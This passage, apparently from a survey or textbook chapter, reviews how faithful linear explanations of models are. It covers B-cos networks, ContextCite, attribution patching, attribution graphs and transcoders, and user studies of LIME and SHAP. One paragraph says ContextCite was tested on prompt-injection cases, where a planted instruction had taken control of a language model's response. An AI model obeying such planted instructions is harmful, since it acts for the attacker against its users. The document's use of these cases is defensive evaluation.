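| (3, 4) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| (3.1, 4) | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| (3, 4.1) | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| (0, 4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.15 |
| (6, 8) | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

The frozen map gives the second feature a coefficient of zero, but lowering that feature from 4 to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The feature affects the output through the angle between the input and the weights, and the frozen map holds that angle fixed. For small changes, the tangent model is more accurate.

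The frozen map correctly predicts the effect of removing the first feature, and of multiplying both features by the same factor, which leaves the angle unchanged. The second result also holds for a whole network made only of B-cos layers. But it is of little use for images, because Böhle and colleagues represent each colour value c by the pair c and 1 − c, and doubling both never gives a valid image.

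Gradient times input assigns 2.95 to the first feature and −1.15 to the second, which also add up to 1.8. As with other frozen maps, more than one explanation can reconstruct the output exactly. A self-explaining network's penalty for this unit would be 0.48, the distance between the two sets of coefficients, but B-cos training has no such term. Researchers who call B-cos explanations faithful by construction mean that the contributions exactly describe the arithmetic at x. This doesn't establish how the output depends on each feature.

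### Converting language models and graph networks

Experiments can test whether W(x)x predicts larger changes in a trained network. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT, a pretrained language model used here to classify texts, and two related models. It removed the constants, replaced all linear layers with B-cos layers (B = 1.5) and trained the result on the classification task. For BERT, accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1 to 89.9 percent on film reviews. With 20 extra rounds of pretraining, accuracy on film reviews rose to 91.8 percent.

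They then masked from 10 to 90 percent of the text, starting with the words that each explanation ranked highest, and recorded the average fall in the predicted class's probability in percentage points. A larger fall indicates a better explanation.

| Model and explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
| Ordinary BERT, best method for each task | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
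| B-cos BERT, gradient times input | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos BERT, W(x)x | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

W(x)x did best on all three tasks, leading the best alternative within B-cos BERT by 5 to 15 points. It therefore ranks words well by the effect of masking them, even though its construction doesn't guarantee that. Comparisons between B-cos BERT and ordinary BERT are less informative, because B-cos BERT may simply react more strongly to masking. LIME's result, for example, improved by 13 to 19 points when it explained B-cos BERT instead of ordinary BERT.

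W(x)x did not score highest on every test. Wang, Rao and colleagues joined texts of different classes and measured how much credit each method assigned to the correct segment. On film reviews, W(x)x scored 70.3 percent, while a sampling method for Shapley values scored 71.3 percent on ordinary BERT.

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extended the design to graph networks, which process items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer adds up information from neighbouring items, and because addition is linear, the score still has the form W(x)x. On two chemical data sets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On digits converted to graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

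For three tasks, Groß and colleagues knew which items determined the class. They selected as many top-ranked items as there were known items, then divided the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Method | Patterns planted in random graphs | Molecules with two halogen atoms | Digits as graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary network | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
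| GSAT, a network trained to select relevant parts | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| W(x)x, B-cos network | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The ordinary network may have used other items to identify the class, and a faithful explanation of it would then score low. They leave direct tests of faithfulness to future work.

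### Robust training and readable gradients

Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful input changes also tend to have gradients that people find easier to interpret. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this training aligned weights more closely with inputs. In the experiment on boundary gradients described earlier, the network trained this way had more of its gradient on the object, and its gradient differed less between the input and the boundary.

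A linear classifier shows why this might happen. The most harmful change to the input of length ε lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖, so robust training penalizes long coefficient vectors. In the two-channel example, the best coefficients without this penalty point along (1, −1). As ε approaches 1, their direction approaches (1, 0), the covariance pattern, which shows where the signal is. Both sets of coefficients describe their own classifiers exactly, but the robust ones are more readable here because they belong to a less accurate classifier that no longer uses the suppressor.

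Resisting harmful changes to the input is also different from having a stable gradient. Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient can be large, so a small change to the input can still alter the prediction. Robust training aims to keep the output stable, and any gain in gradient stability is a side effect.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

Converting a network produces a different classifier, so explanations of the converted network don't apply to the original. In the hate speech data, 49 percent of the test texts containing the word "black" had the toxic label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53 percent of them, and B-cos BERT gave it to 57 percent with B = 1.5 and 74 percent with B = 2.5. An auditor who used a B-cos version to study the ordinary model would overestimate how often it labels such texts toxic.

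Someone choosing a new classifier can decide whether more readable coefficients are worth the loss of accuracy. That option isn't available when the classifier is already in use, and the B-cos experiments give little reason to expect such a classifier's exact coefficients to be readable. Böhle and colleagues also trained small image networks with B = 1, which makes them piecewise linear like ReLU networks. W(x)x was just as exact for these networks, but it was worse at locating the right image in the grid test than for networks with larger B.

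## Intervention experiments in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers can change part of the prompt or a number inside the model, run the model again, and compare the result with a linear explanation's prediction. This lets them measure that prediction's error even though nobody has a complete explanation of the model.

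The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention heads move information between positions in the text, using the attention weights described earlier. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its hidden activations.

### Removing parts of the prompt

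*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the parts of a long text that led a language model to write a particular statement when answering a question about the text. These can differ from the parts that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the text supports it.

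The method resembles LIME, with sentences as the on/off features:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, with every selection equally likely.
2. Compute the probability that the model would still write the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model with an L1 penalty to the results. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

The L1 penalty matters because there are often more sentences than runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and the method used 32 runs, too few to determine 98 coefficients by ordinary least squares. The penalty works if only a few sentences matter, as was usually true in the researchers' summarization and question-answering data. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of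 their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. They also made new random deletions and compared the predicted ranking of their effects with the actual ranking. With 32 runs, the method matched or outperformed four alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time and adding up attention weights. Attention weights did almost as well as the method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

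The random deletions remove half of the sentences on average, so the second test mainly shows that the linear model works for texts missing about half their sentences. It may work less well for the full text, particularly if the text repeats itself. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and −2 if neither is. A least-squares fit to the four equally likely combinations of present and deleted sentences gives each sentence a coefficient of 3.

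| Sentences present | Actual log-odds | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5.5 |
| One | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 |

The answer depends on having at least one of two sentences, so deleting only one from the full text changes nothing. The linear model wrongly predicts that this deletion will lower the log-odds by 3. However, its coefficients at least show that both sentences are relevant, whereas deleting sentences one at a time would give both a score of zero.

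Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on cases where the cause of the model's response was known. In these cases, an instruction planted in the text had taken control of the response, an attack known as prompt injection. The method gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

### Estimating a patch from the gradient

Researchers study a model's internals by patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. For example, the next word after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" should be "Anna". Changing "Tom gave" to "Anna gave" makes "Tom" the right answer. Researchers run the model on both prompts, then rerun the first with one attention head's activation taken from the second. If the log-probability of "Anna" falls, the head's activation affects the choice of name.

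Every component needs its own run, and a single layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons. Attribution patching is a much cheaper approximation. If M is the output that researchers care about, a is a component's activation and δ is the change that the patch would make, then

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ.

This is the change that the tangent model at a predicts. One gradient calculation gives the estimates for all components at once.

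In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split the difference between the measured and estimated effects into two parts:

error = ½δᵀHδ + remainder.

H contains the second derivatives of M, the rates at which its slopes change as the activation changes. The first part is therefore the effect of curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder comes from changes in the curvature between the original and patched activations. If those changes are limited, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's length, whereas the general curvature bound for tangent models shrinks only with the square.

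The Hessian H is far too large to compute in full for most components, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass through the network. Adding ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate works well when the patch is small. For larger patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each step.

To see why the steps are necessary, suppose the output is a/(1 + a), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and a patch changes a from 0 to 2.

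| Method | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | 0.67 |
| Attribution patching | 2.00 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −2.00 |
| Second-order correction, two steps | 0.13 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.60 |

The gradient is steeper at 0 than along the rest of the path, so attribution patching overestimates the effect. The one-step correction treats the curvature at 0 as constant up to 2, so it overshoots so far that the corrected estimate has the wrong sign.

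According to Zhang and Wang, earlier corrections failed because they used only the curvature of the patched component. A component with no curvature of its own can still have a curved effect on the output, for example if a later layer squares its value. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the component's own curvature as the correction produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

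Zhang and Wang tested their method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the name task, the model has to choose the right person, as in the example with Anna and Tom. In the year task, it has to complete a time span with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
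|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The best result on Llama-3.1-8B was an 82 percent reduction in error, on the name task. The same method reduced error by only about 8 percent on factual recall. The factual recall prompts differed by a randomly chosen token, which could produce unusually large patches, but the year task also used random tokens and improved much more. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as in the example above.

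On smaller models, integrated gradients computed along the path of the patch was usually about as accurate as the five-step correction for the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang consider integrated gradients too computationally demanding for the larger models. But by their own count, ten integration points need as many backward passes as five correction steps, so the correction's advantage on large models is less clear than they suggest.

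Better estimates can change which components researchers study. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th. The size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate can help identify such errors. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

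### Checking some of the estimates

Another way to improve the estimates is to measure some components exactly and use the errors to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. Their method patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

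With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the correction gave an average error 17 to 26 percent lower than using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The median error used for the correction has to come from a representative sample. When it came from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found almost all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters mainly to people who need accurate values for many components.

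Errors can also recur across prompts. A correction learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 percent in two models. But the same approach raised the error on the name task by 52 percent in one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where attribution patching gave those heads large estimates. The errors on those prompts may not be typical.

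The accuracy of attribution patching can vary widely between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or "left" with "right", and compared attribution patching's estimates with the measured effects of patching selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance.

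The largest discrepancies in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In several layers, attribution patching estimated an effect close to zero where patching measured a clearly negative one. Leaving out these instructions barely changed the correlation (0.097), although the rank correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The cause can't be identified because the two models differ in too many ways, so anyone who uses attribution patching on a new model should first check a sample of its estimates.

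Even an exact patch measures only the effect of one change relative to one other prompt. If two heads each provide enough information to choose the right name, patching only one of them may have no effect, while patching both changes the answer. Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't solve this problem, because it treats each component separately and leaves out the second-order terms that link them.

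### Freezing a whole model

Attribution patching uses the tangent model, which has the correct slope at one activation. Golden instead builds a frozen linear map, called the detached Jacobian, from the whole prompt to the final activation, which the model uses to select the next token. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, and "detached" refers to the software command that treats a number as a constant when computing those slopes.

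The denominators in the normalization steps, the attention weights, and one factor in each product inside the MLPs stay fixed at their values for the prompt. The models Golden studied also add no constants in most of their layers. The rest of the calculation therefore consists of matrix multiplications and additions, which combine into one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding up the products reproduces the final activation.

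The relative error of one in a million mentioned earlier comes from rounding, since it rises to one in a thousand with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian alone does not reproduce the output, because the tangent model also needs a constant. But the frozen map has the wrong slope, as in the earlier x² example, so it makes worse predictions than the tangent model for nearby inputs.

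Golden also used the maps to look for words associated with the model's calculation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". A few directions in each matrix accounted for most of its effect. On the output side, these directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "one". On the input side, many corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

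These results depend partly on the choice of what to freeze. Many language models contain products of the form Swish(u)·v, where u and v are computed from the same activations. Golden freezes Swish(u), so v gets all the credit. To trace outputs back to neurons, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) freezes only the sigmoid factor in Swish and divides the credit equally between u and v.

Both rules reproduce the output exactly, as the frozen maps of x₁x₂ do. But setting either u or v to zero while keeping the other fixed would make the product zero, so neither rule's shares predict the effects of both interventions.

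### Attribution graphs

A matrix that covers a whole model shows how the prompt relates to the output, but not the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed to study those steps. The graphs connect tokens in the prompt, learned features inside the model and possible next tokens. Learned features, unlike the input features discussed in earlier sections, are units that the researchers train to respond to recognizable patterns, such as a word in a title or a sum that ends in 5.

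The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. It has millions of learned features, but only a small number are active at any token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, record the active learned features and add constants that make up for the transcoder's errors.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values for this prompt.
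4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the coefficient that links it to the later one. The result is the strength of the edge between them.
5. Remove features and edges with little influence on the output.

Because the remaining links are linear, the edges leading into a learned feature add up to its input. Suppose an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a coefficient of 1.5, so its edge is 3, and a second edge is −1. The later feature receives an input of 2. Switching off the earlier feature would reduce this input to −1, and the later feature would become inactive.

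In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to learned features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to "DAG".

The constants in step 2 force the graph's calculation to match the original model on the chosen prompt, so exact agreement on that prompt is no evidence that the graph matches how the model works. The same is true of other frozen maps. Without these constants, and with the attention weights free to change, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases. The test left out tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so it was harder than a test on average text.

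### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by switching off each learned feature in turn and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's measure of one feature's influence on another, which combines all the paths between them. The average rank correlation was 0.72.

This is good evidence that the graphs can identify which features strongly affect each other. But the calculation uses absolute values for both influence and measured change, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts an increase or a decrease. Also, with attention frozen, the linear calculation nearly guarantees that changing a feature has the predicted effect on directly connected features, so it is more informative to test whether the effect then spreads to other features as predicted.

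In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same intervention in the original model and in the linearized version, then compared the resulting changes in activation. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Over the following layers, the predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could become completely wrong.

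The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause much of the error in size. If an intervention doubles all the activations at one position, normalization in the original model cancels the doubling. With a frozen denominator, the doubling carries through to the next layer. The researchers also froze attention in both models during this test, so the results don't include errors caused by changes in attention.

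The case studies used less precise tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of related features and checked whether the output moved in the expected direction. Switching the features off often didn't change the output noticeably, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They also tried intervening at different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. Such experiments can support a proposed mechanism, but they don't confirm the individual edge strengths.

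*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also based its experiments on *Circuit Tracing*. It tested whether Qwen-3 language models choose "a" or "an" using an internal representation of the noun that comes next. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The graphs contained learned features for "accountant" before the model had written "an" or "accountant".

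The researchers switched off such features where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. For nouns that need "an", switching the features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Neither intervention had much effect for nouns that need "a", the article the models tend to choose anyway. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

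They then repeated the interventions while holding all other learned features fixed. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that, as in the graphs, the features for the noun act largely through later features. This is more detailed evidence for a particular causal chain than a change in the output alone would be. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied similar graphs to an image generator and had the effects judged by people who did not know which images came from an intervention.

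### Why attention is missing from the graphs

An attention head multiplies the information at each earlier position by an attention weight and adds up the results. Freezing the attention weights makes this step linear, but it also removes any effect that works by changing them. The graph then shows what information the head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

*Circuit Tracing* includes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Language models often do this with attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The first "Aunt" is therefore important to the prediction, but the paper's attribution graph mainly connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally".

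Suppose the head has an attention weight of 0.9 on "Sally", and the information there would add 5 points to the score for "Sally" at a weight of 1. The head then contributes 4.5 points. If someone changes the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" and the attention weight falls to 0.1, the contribution drops to 0.5. A graph with the weight frozen at 0.9 predicts no change through this path. Rerunning the model on the edited prompt, as in the experiments with deleted sentences, would reveal the effect.

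The problem is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model answered "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph traced the answer to a learned feature active just after the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Further experiments found learned features that respond to correct options and play an important part in the answer, apparently by directing attention to those options.

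Attention weights are hard to include in an explanation because they depend on products. The model computes two lists of numbers for each position, one representing the information relevant to that position and the other representing the information it contains. The weight between two positions depends on multiplying the first list from one position by the second list from the other. An explanation would therefore have to assign credit to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless for some prompts because they don't explain the attention weights.

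### Do transcoders compute what the MLPs compute?

Using attribution graphs also means assuming that a transcoder computes its outputs in much the same way as the MLP it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this assumption on 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for transcoder features that closely match a single neuron in the original MLP, both in the inputs that activate them and in what they add to the output.

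In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features made up between 58 and 83 percent of all feature activations, depending on model size. They also best reproduced the MLP's slopes, meaning how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The other features mostly did not match these slopes and varied more between transcoders trained from different random starting points. A transcoder can therefore reproduce an MLP's outputs reasonably well but poorly represent how it responds to interventions.

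Shabalin and Piotrowski also built simplified models directly from neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders at reproducing both the MLP's outputs and the model's predictions. After Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, neurons gave more accurate predictions than transcoders but were still worse at reproducing the MLP's outputs. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore make little difference to the model's predictions.

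Transcoders were much better than neurons at finding features for specific word pairs. The best feature for a pair was most active on that pair in 76 percent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. So neurons may be better for predicting the effects of interventions in later layers, while transcoders can identify specific concepts that no single neuron represents. The 13 transcoders differ from those Anthropic trained for Claude, and the share of neuron-like features varied with the training method.

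Arora and colleagues build attribution graphs from neurons and automate their interpretation. Their system groups neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output. A language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's attributions, which gives the description a score. For questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for attributions to the prompt and 0.81 for contributions to the output. With descriptions written by people, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.65.

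These scores measure how well a description matches the attributions, so a description can score well even if the attributions are wrong. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were involved in harmful medical advice, and they could influence the model's response by changing the neurons' activations. This intervention is more direct evidence that the groups affect the model's behaviour.

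## Experiments with people who read linear explanations

To test whether explanations help readers, experiments measure three main outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they notice its mistakes, and how confident they feel. An explanation can improve one without improving the others.

### Logistic coefficients

Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own company, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of 36. Each question gave an input, the coefficients of two small models and the output of each model. One was a logistic regression, and the other was the proposed alternative, which replaces the S-curve with a straight line. Participants had to say whether each output would rise or fall after a change in one feature, and by roughly how much.

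Participants predicted the direction slightly more often for the straight-line model than for the logistic model, by between 3 and 16 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). For the size of the change, the gap was between 23 and 50 points. The most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. But most participants said neither model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the straight-line model, and one preferred the logistic model.

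Predicting a logistic model's output means converting the probability to odds, multiplying by the odds ratio and converting back. Dervovic and colleagues worked through an example but didn't measure how often people get these steps wrong. They didn't tell participants what kind of model they were seeing, so even someone who knew the method had no clear reason to use it. A participant who assumed the output changes in proportion to the coefficient would have predicted the straight-line model correctly but not the logistic one. The study therefore shows that coefficients alone are a poor guide to a logistic model's probabilities, but it didn't test how well people do when they know the coefficients are in log-odds.

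The straight-line versions ranked cases by risk almost as well as the originals. But they set every risk below about 7 percent to 0 and every risk above about 93 percent to 100 percent, so they are unsuitable when the difference between 97 and 99.99 percent matters.

### Visible and hidden coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, so there were no odds to convert. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two or eight features and, separately, whether participants could see its coefficients. For ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference came from how the researchers presented the model.

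The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw these two coefficients predicted the model's output best. Those who saw eight coefficients did worse than both groups that saw none.

People who saw a model's two coefficients didn't follow it more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its average error was smaller than the participants'. People who saw the two coefficients reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment with 750 people found no significant difference in confidence.

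The researchers tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding $1.05 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, and the second experiment confirmed the result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes for the coefficients' harmful effect. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of rooms. Participants had also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and a good guess would have left them with too high a price in mind. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and the harmful effect disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step, but the harm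 returned, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual, visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference, which supports the idea that the coefficients had been a distraction.

Predicting a model's output and catching its errors also require different knowledge. Someone who knows the bathroom coefficient can work out what the model will predict. To see that the prediction is wrong, they must also know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment.

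### LIME's original user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could help people choose between two classifiers that distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. They trained one on the original newsgroup posts, which included misleading words such as "Posting", and the other on a cleaned version.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
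|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers saw explanations of up to six newsgroup posts and chose which of two classifiers they expected to do better in the real world. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have chosen the worse one. In all four versions of the experiment, each with 100 people, participants were good at picking the better classifier, and they did better with LIME than with a method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. But every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone.

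In another test, workers used the explanations to mark words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. The workers had no training in machine learning, but they knew which words had to do with religion.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to classify any animal on snow as a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They asked the students the same questions before and after showing them LIME's explanations.

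| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, although a second look at the photographs may have contributed to it. The students also never saw explanations from a classifier that ignored snow, so the experiment can't show whether they would have wrongly suspected that it relied on snow. In the watermark study described earlier, attribution maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to treat it as a sign of a dog, so similar maps could raise false alarms.

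### Predicting a nonlinear model on new inputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that some earlier experiments were flawed because participants saw explanations of the test inputs. A LIME explanation usually includes the surrogate's predicted probability, so participants could often read the answer from it. In the paper's main test, participants instead studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output for other inputs without explanations. In a second test, participants saw an explanation of one input and predicted the output for an altered version. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true class.

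Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of neural networks, first without help and then with one of five kinds of explanation. With LIME, accuracy on data about people's incomes rose from about 71 to 82 percent, a gain of 11 points (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 20). On film reviews, the gain was 1 point (95 percent confidence interval: −9 to 11).

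The income result was the only significant one among ten combinations of method and data. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13 percent of the time, so the evidence for LIME is encouraging but not conclusive.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On the income data, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points, so the ratings did not clearly show which explanations helped.

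*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use attributions by asking 335 people to predict the outputs of models with five features. One group saw no explanations, another saw signed attributions from LIME or SHAP as bars, and a third saw only the bars that supported the prediction. People who could see signed bars during the test did significantly better than people without explanations. But in a smaller study, in which 20 students thought aloud, everyone who saw signed bars eventually added them. SHAP's bars add up to the output minus the average output, so adding them largely reveals the answer.

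People who had trained with either kind of bar also did better when they could no longer see the bars, which is a better sign of learning, although the details varied between data sets. The bars without signs were easier to misread. One student, for example, decided that a wine's class depended on whether its acidity was more important than its alcohol, whatever the actual values were.

A companion study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compared linear surrogates with decision trees as explanations of neural networks. Its 340 participants tried to predict the networks' outputs for wines or mushrooms. The researchers chose inputs on which each surrogate matched the network's output 90 percent of the time, so a participant who applied the surrogate perfectly would have scored 90 percent.

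When people predicted outputs for mushrooms with the explanation in view, they scored 65.6 percent using coefficients and 78.7 percent using trees. On wines, with the explanation no longer visible, people who had learned from coefficients scored 72.3 percent, and those who had learned from trees scored 63.9 percent. When people had to change one feature of a wine to reverse the network's prediction, they succeeded only 43.6 percent of the time with coefficients, though this was better than the 26.8 percent with trees. Because the surrogates were equally accurate, the differences in predicting outputs came from how people read and remembered the explanations. Everyone saw explanations at some point, so the study can't show how much either kind helped compared with no explanation.

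Comprehension checks excluded another 165 people from the first study and 300 from the second. The results therefore come from people who had shown they understood the display, and a typical loan applicant might do worse.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual against no explanation. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single point significantly improved both understanding and the trust people showed through their decisions.

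### Confidence without better decisions

People can also become more confident without making better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. Some cases came with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features, and others had none.

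None of the versions significantly changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, but these estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. However, with three of the versions, the odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds without an explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The concern is reasonable, but they inferred it from confidence and accuracy, which don't directly show how often the explanations made people follow the model.

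Attributions can increase readers' confidence even when the model is wrong, because they explain wrong outputs as well as right ones. In the earlier lending example, the income term, the debt term and the intercept add up to the applicant's score whether or not the applicant repays the loan. The sum shows why the model classified the applicant as "will repay", but it is not additional evidence that the classification is right.

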